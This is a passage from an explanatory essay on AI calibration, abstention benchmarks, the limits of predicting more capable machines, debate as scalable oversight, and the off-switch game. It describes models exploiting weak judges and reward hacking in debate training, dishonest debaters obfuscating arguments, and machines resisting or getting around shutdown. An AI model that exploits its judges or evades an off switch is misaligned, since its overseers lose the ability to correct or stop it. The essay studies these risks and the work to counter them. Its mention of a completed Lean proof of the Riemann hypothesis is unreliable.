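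Post-training could teach models to decline to answer, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences can also reward bluffing.

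Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in each question. To encourage a model to answer only when its confidence p is above some threshold t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model with 60% confidence would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it does better to decline and score 0. With 80% confidence, answering is worth 0.2.

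This arithmetic proves that ordinary scoring rewards bluffing, but it cannot show how much of models' overconfidence comes from scoring. Experiments that compare models before and after particular kinds of training provide more direct evidence.

### Questions that models should not answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer or do not give enough information for one. In the opening example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give it. The prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram, but the owner hasn't said what the dog weighs. Other questions rest on false premises or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also made ordinary mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting the information that came before the final question.

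A small language model judged whether each reply declined to give a definite answer. Its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

The results ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference to the average, with Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights performing about equally well. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average for two models compared with the versions they were built from. They got worse even in mathematics, where reasoning made them more accurate on questions that had answers.

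Kirichenko and colleagues also tested models saved at successive stages of post-training. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made the models less likely to decline to answer. This supports the scoring argument, because such rewards give a model no reason to say that a problem cannot be solved.

The reasoning models had often noticed the difficulty, expressing more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. A prompt describing when to decline also improved the results in AbstentionBench. These models, which are now old, had some ability to detect unanswerable questions but often failed to use it. Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion that models have a fundamental inability to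 reason about uncertainty therefore goes further than their evidence.

### The claim that language models cannot assess their ignorance

Norelli (2023) argues in a doctoral thesis, *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, that language models cannot assess what they do not know. The thesis contains mixed evidence. One table includes scores on "known unknowns", a test of telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Google's PaLM model scored 50% with 8 billion weights and 73.9% with 540 billion, while the average person scored 80.2%. In AbstentionBench, later models declined nearly all the unanswerable questions from this test.

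A more demanding test uses questions that have answers the model may not know. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

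When the question does not mention scoring, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When told to guess (last row), GPT-5-mini answered another 61.7% of the questions but gained only 5.8 percentage points in accuracy. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it could choose whether to answer. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from separate runs, but the model was clearly better than chance at identifying what it did not know.

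Norelli also discusses the hypothesis that a model might assess its ignorance by producing several answers, comparing them, and answering "I don't know" if they conflicted. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a similar method on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. With one point deducted for each error, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.52. But it lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models, including a drop from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer competing on accuracy would have reason not to use it.

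The four models also adjusted to the stakes, though not enough. The researchers offered them partial credit for declining, which has the same effect as a penalty for errors. With one exception, the models declined more often each time the credit rose. But when the credit was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, every model scored below zero without the comparison method and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Norelli's claim is therefore too strong, but these models still overestimated their accuracy. The newer models that have replaced them may do better.

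### Saying what is missing

"I don't know" is more useful when it comes with a description of what would help. *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (Sahoo, June 2026) describes an attempt to train a model to provide one. The model fills in a short certificate that describes the gap in its knowledge, lists the concepts it would need, suggests a search, and gives its confidence that it doesn't know the answer.

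Sahoo had the language model Qwen3-14B combine questions from pairs of fields, such as biology and economics, into 7,347 new questions that a specialist in one field supposedly could not answer. Sahoo then trained the same model with rewards for using the correct format, listing at least three concepts, and suggesting a search that shared words with a reference list.

On 735 questions held back for testing, 99.46% of the certificates had a valid format and most listed at least four concepts, so the model had learned to fill in the form. The word overlap between its concepts and the reference concepts, which is closer to a test of content, rose only from 0.0421 to 0.0436 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sahoo did not check whether the model could answer the questions, and included no easy ones for which a certificate would be a mistake, so a model that claimed ignorance of everything could have done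 just as well.

### Forecasting

In all these tests, somebody already knows the right answers, so the answers may be in a model's training data. Forecasting avoids this problem if the model makes its predictions before the events happen.

Researchers often use the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated and scores 0.25. A second forecaster says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. She is also calibrated but scores 0.09, because she can usually tell wet days from dry ones. The Brier score therefore measures knowledge as well as calibration.

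In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a forecasting system from GPT-4 and a news search. It was almost as well calibrated as the combined forecasts of people on prediction websites, but less accurate overall, with a Brier score of 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149 (lower is better). GPT-4 is several generations old, so the gap does not describe today's systems. But the study shows that a machine can estimate its own uncertainty fairly well even when its forecasts are less accurate than the crowd's.

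### Gaps that nobody has pointed out

If a model understands a question about someone's birthday and recognises that it doesn't know the answer, that is a known gap. Other gaps are harder to recognise because the model cannot frame the question, just as King William III could not have wondered about nuclear war.

Most of these tests can reveal only known gaps in a model's knowledge, because a person or another program has already written the questions. The AbstentionBench questions with false premises or missing information go a little further, because the model has to find the fault itself. Forecasting tests are also limited to questions that have already been written. Someone could have been perfectly calibrated on a list of questions about 2020 and still have missed the pandemic if the list had no question about one.

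Sahoo calls the combined questions "unknown unknowns", but a language model wrote them, so the model could evidently frame them. Sahoo also tried to distinguish ordinary questions, harder versions and combined questions by how much a model's responses changed when a question was reworded. This method classified 44.9% of 900 questions correctly, compared with 33.3% by chance.

A proper test would need a model that lacks a concept its examiners have. Researchers could train one only on text from before 1896, the year Henri Becquerel discovered that uranium salts darken photographic plates even in the dark. They could then describe his plates to the model and see whether it concluded that its physics was missing something. This test could not reveal gaps in the model's knowledge that its examiners share.

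### Whether a calibrated machine has Socratic ignorance

Socratic ignorance requires recognising that one does not know something, but a machine can behave correctly without recognising anything. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it would reply "I don't know" to gibberish too. By contrast, the reasoning models in AbstentionBench often expressed doubt and then gave a definite answer anyway.

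Evidence that a model recognises its own ignorance is stronger if its uncertainty affects how it handles unfamiliar questions. GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong, and the four models from February 2026 became more cautious when errors carried larger penalties. The database program could do neither. No test of behaviour can establish that a machine has a conscious feeling of doubt, which a sceptic may require for recognition, but the same limit applies to tests of other people.

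Norelli makes a better objection, that recognising ignorance matters because it leads people to inquire. Socrates admitted that he didn't know and then kept inquiring. A model that only declines a question may be well calibrated, but it resembles him less than one that goes on to look for the answer, and abstention tests don't measure whether a model does this.

People are often badly calibrated too. In an experiment from the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students to give ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of certain quantities. About 43% of the true values fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. The questions were too different from SimpleQA's to show whether people or machines are more overconfident, but the results show that something can have a mind and still be overconfident.

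Weather forecasters are much better calibrated about rain, probably because they soon find out whether they were right. Developers can give a model similar feedback in training by using a measure such as the Brier score, which rewards the model for stating a confidence that matches how often it is right.

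## What makers can know and judge about a machine that exceeds them

A machine that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong is easier to rely on, but its makers also want to know what it will do, and they become less able to predict that when it becomes more capable than they are. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge faced this problem when he tried to write a story about a mind with artificially amplified intelligence. LessWrong's page *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection of the editor John Campbell's reply: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

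### Predicting the result but not the moves

Campbell's objection resembles Yudkowsky's point that predicting all of a chess program's moves would take as much skill as the program has. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, limits this point to activities too complicated for perfect play. That excludes noughts and crosses, which a careful adult already plays as well as any machine can.

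As a reader of the entry objects, someone could in principle predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who spent one second on each would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its calculation.

Makers who cannot predict a machine's individual actions can still know something about the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak at chess to distinguish the two players' moves, so he would guess the same next move for either, yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend may be unable to predict a single turn but still know where the drive will end.

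*Vingean uncertainty* distinguishes predicting a program's moves from predicting whether it will win, using an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a person playing against it writes down how likely they think each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The person therefore has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good one that the person overlooked, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

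Such predictions depend on knowing the machine's goal. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that a person can predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, but only if they know the thermostat's setting. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program. Developers of a trained model choose the rewards, and training may produce a goal that fits those rewards but differs from the one they intended. If they are mistaken about the goal, a more capable model is more likely to bring about an outcome other than the one they expect.

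### What no general procedure can decide

Makers have no general method for predicting what a machine will do by examining its program. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The same limit applies to many other questions about behaviour. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever print the word "launch". To find out whether a program M stops, someone could write a new program that runs M with its output hidden and prints "launch" when M finishes. The checker's result for the new program would show whether M stops, so no such checker can exist.

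In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to AI in 2021 and concluded that no general procedure can decide whether a machine will harm people.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that this conclusion does not follow. Fox calls a trait semantic if it depends only on which output a machine gives for each input, and syntactic if it also depends on how the machine works. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits, and Fox argues that the traits people care about are probably syntactic. For example, two machines may give identical answers, but if one of them briefly writes a secret into memory where an observer could read it, only the other keeps the secret contained. Speed can matter too. If a driverless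 bus full of children has one second to avoid a cliff, a program that takes an hour to find the right answer is not a moral driver.

Fox claims only that Rice's theorem leaves open whether anyone can decide these traits. Requiring programs to be fast does not make the problem much easier. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program M for n steps, and print "launch" if M has stopped by then and "wait" if it has not. This program always answers fairly quickly, but it is harmless for every n only if M never stops. So a checker that worked only for quick programs like this one would still solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

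People can still prove things about a particular machine, because Rice's theorem only rules out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every machine. For example, makers can put any machine, even one they don't understand, behind a short program that passes on the answers "yes" and "no" and replaces everything else with "no". They can then prove that the combination never prints "launch". Fox quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote that "we would be toast" if the task were to control a highly intelligent machine that arrived as a finished black box. But people decide what to build, so they can choose designs that allow proofs.

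Developers of large neural networks have mostly not proved how their networks will behave. A network that reads texts of limited length performs a finite calculation, so Rice's theorem does not rule out testing it on every possible input. But if its vocabulary has 50,000 word pieces, the number of texts 1,000 pieces long has about 4,700 digits. A proof would have to use some regularity in the network to avoid testing them all, and nobody knows how to find such a regularity for a property as broad as honesty.

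### Checking an answer instead of finding one

Even when makers cannot predict a machine's answer, they may be able to check it. Suppose a bookkeeper has 60 unpaid invoices and needs to find which of them add up exactly to a payment. There are 2^60 possible combinations, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need over 36 years to try them all. Cleverer methods are faster, but no known method is quick for every large collection of invoices. If a machine proposes a combination, the bookkeeper can check it by adding up a few numbers. This problem, like Sudoku, is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly.

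Proof assistants such as Lean extend this advantage to mathematics. A small program, the kernel, checks each step of a formal proof against a fixed set of logical rules. The proof's correctness does not depend on who or what found it, or on whether anybody understands it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a large team then wrote a formal version, finished in 2014, which proof assistants checked completely. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far too long for human referees, but the same method works for it.

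People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. If someone defined "prime number" wrongly, a flawless proof would establish the wrong theorem. They also have to trust the kernel, which is easier because it is short and other programmers can write independent versions.

Makers could also use proofs to control programs, by refusing to run any program that arrives without a proof that it meets a stated requirement. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because they only have to check the proof they receive. They will, however, reject some harmless programs because nobody can prove them harmless. A machine that had to prove its successor reliable could also run into the Löbian obstacle. The requirement also has to be exact enough to state in a formal language. That is easy for "never write to this part of the memory", but nobody has a formal definition of "never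 mislead the user".

### Debate before a weaker judge

Some answers have no short proof that a person can check. If the machine tells the bookkeeper that no combination of invoices matches the payment, for instance, the bookkeeper may have no sum to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second machine look for mistakes in the first one's answer. The two AI systems play a zero-sum game in which each answers a question and then they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

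In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge, who did not know about the passport problem or the express service, only has to assess the last point in dispute. The debate stays short because it follows one line of argument instead of covering everything relevant to Alaska and Bali.

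In this way, a judge can settle very large questions with very little work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge asks her how many are in each half of the range. If she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it, Bob points out that the second number is wrong. She then has to divide that half again, and after at most seven divisions she must defend a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge can see that 91 is 7 × 13. For a range up to a billion, 30 divisions are enough. If Alice tells the truth from the start, Bob never has a false count to attack.

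Irving and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. With perfect play on both sides, an efficient judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. If Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to a wrong one, the judge needs to read only the location Bob gives and the step itself, which is about 23 bits for a calculation with a million elementary steps.

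### What debate assumes

These theorems assume that the judge never gets the small steps wrong and that the debaters play perfectly. For real debates, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can test. They give several reasons it might fail. Judges may cling to their existing beliefs. One debater may be so much stronger that the other cannot expose its lies, though using two copies of the same model should keep them roughly equal. An argument may also depend on concepts the judge lacks, or on weighing many pieces of weak evidence that no single line of argument covers.

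The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" avoided most of these difficulties. A small network acted as judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. However, the debaters could not lie about a pixel's colour, and most verbal arguments have no such safeguard.

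Another difficulty is that, even with a perfect judge, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into pieces so hard that an honest opponent cannot locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also appeared in earlier experiments. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime and divides this into many smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but he may have no feasible way to find a factor and so cannot say which smaller claim is false.

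In their solution, Bob instead gives each of Alice's smaller claims a probability of being true, and she has to pick one of his figures and show that it is too high or too low. If Alice does not know where the factor is either, she has no reliable way to do this, so Bob wins. But an honest Alice can now lose with a correct argument if tiny changes in the probabilities would change its conclusion. The protocol guarantees her a win only if she can find a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had to correct their definition of stability after an error turned up in the main theorem of an earlier version.

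### What tests of debate found

The evidence from human judges is modestly encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser, assigned to the true or the false side, made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The starting figures are low because about half the judges were meant to begin with a false belief about the topic. Even so, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

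The single adviser in that study was also a weak baseline, because it had to defend falsehoods half the time. A fairer comparison would let the adviser argue for its own best answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that its authors knew of no public test in which any such method of supervision had beaten consulting a leading model in this way, at least with human judges. Carro and colleagues do not provide one either.

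Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may have been chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Five pairings is a small sample, but it makes sense that a critic that knows no more than the judge would add little.

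Debate may not suit every weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreements together instead of trying to defeat each other. On average, this worked 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judges, but slightly worse for stronger ones. The result covers one pair of advisers, but it is a warning for the case that matters most here, in which the judge is much less capable than both debaters. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others comparing supervision in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success became less likely in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

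The debaters in all these tests were finished models. Developers would also like to use debate in training, where a model has many chances to learn how to fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and let a weaker model decide its rewards. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed high through much more training. Rewards based on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

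But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, which the judge found persuasive, and it won almost every debate whether or not the answer was right. Limiting objections to at most 150 words solved this, though it also left less room for sound objections. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions of this kind.

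### Questions with nothing to check against

The researchers could score these debates because they already knew the answers. Nobody has a list of correct answers to questions about values. Even if two debaters told the judges everything relevant about whether a city should tear down an old district to build cheaper housing, reasonable judges could still disagree. If most of them agreed, the debaters might have found the best reasons, or they might only have learned what people like to hear. Irving and colleagues accept that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in pictures and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

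Questions about distant effects have right answers, but people may learn them too late, as Wiener's factory owner did. Debating a forecast step by step does not solve this problem if chance plays a part at every step. A dishonest debater can describe a future in which each event is plausible but the whole story is very unlikely. If each of 50 events has a 90% chance of following from the last, the full sequence has only about a 0.5% chance of happening. Irving and colleagues know of no general way for an honest opponent to expose such a story.

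### Machines that are unsure what people want

Makers who cannot check everything a machine does might still want it to let them intervene. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, since it will not achieve the goal if someone switches it off. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences, but start out uncertain about what those are and learn about them from what people do. If someone then reaches for the switch, their action is evidence that the machine was about to do something they did not want.

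Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues formalized this in 2016 as the off-switch game. In the game, a machine considering an action can take it, switch itself off, or defer to a person, who will either allow the action or switch the machine off. Fox cites the game as a case in which people might be able to prove that a machine has a trait they want.

Suppose the machine calculates that its action has a 0.7 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.3 probability of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. On average, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action if it was good and stop it otherwise, so deferring to that person is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The machine therefore does better by letting the person decide whether to switch it off, even without a separate instruction to obey.

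Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. They allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e

This is more than 4 only if e is below 0.3. More generally, if the machine gives the action a probability p of being good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if the person is less likely to make a mistake than the machine.

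### Objections to relying on the machine's uncertainty

A machine that keeps learning about a person's preferences will therefore eventually stop deferring to that person, unless the person never makes mistakes. The table shows this for a person who is wrong 5% of the time.

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
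| 0.90 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

Russell's supporters can answer that this is the right behavior, because a person who overrules a machine that really is right 99% of the time will usually make things worse. That answer is sound if the machine's confidence is justified, but the machine decides by its own estimate. If it is 99% confident in actions that are good only 70% of the time, it will act and average 4, when deferring would have averaged 6.5. An overconfident machine has little incentive to consult people, so the off switch fails when they need it most. Russell's proposal therefore depends on good calibration about people's preferences, which is harder to test than calibration about birthdays.

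The machine also has to learn those preferences from behaviour, and people often act against their own wishes, as when a smoker who wants to stop lights another cigarette. Different people want different things, and the game does not specify whose wishes should count. Asking also takes time. If each request for permission lowers the payoff by 1, deferring in the original example is better only while e is below 0.2. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when people should supervise an agent at all, and proves that under certain conditions the two sides can keep supervision to a minimum without giving up guarantees of safety.

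The game's assumptions about the person are least realistic when the machine is much more capable than the person. Such a machine may propose things that people cannot evaluate, and their error rate could then be far above 5%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges were still wrong 42% of the time after reading a debate. At that rate, deferring in the original example would be worth only 2.8, compared with 4 for acting. Combining judges' answers by weighted vote lowered the error rate to about 35%, which is still too high for deferring to be worth more than acting. The researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and people would do better on many everyday decisions. Better ways of checking a machine's proposals would also give a machine of Russell's kind more reason to defer.

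Makers could instead require the machine to obey the off switch whatever it calculates, and then they would not need to worry about whether it was uncertain enough. But the rule would conflict with the machine's other goals whenever it expected to do better by continuing, and a machine more capable than its makers might get around the rule in a way they had not thought of.
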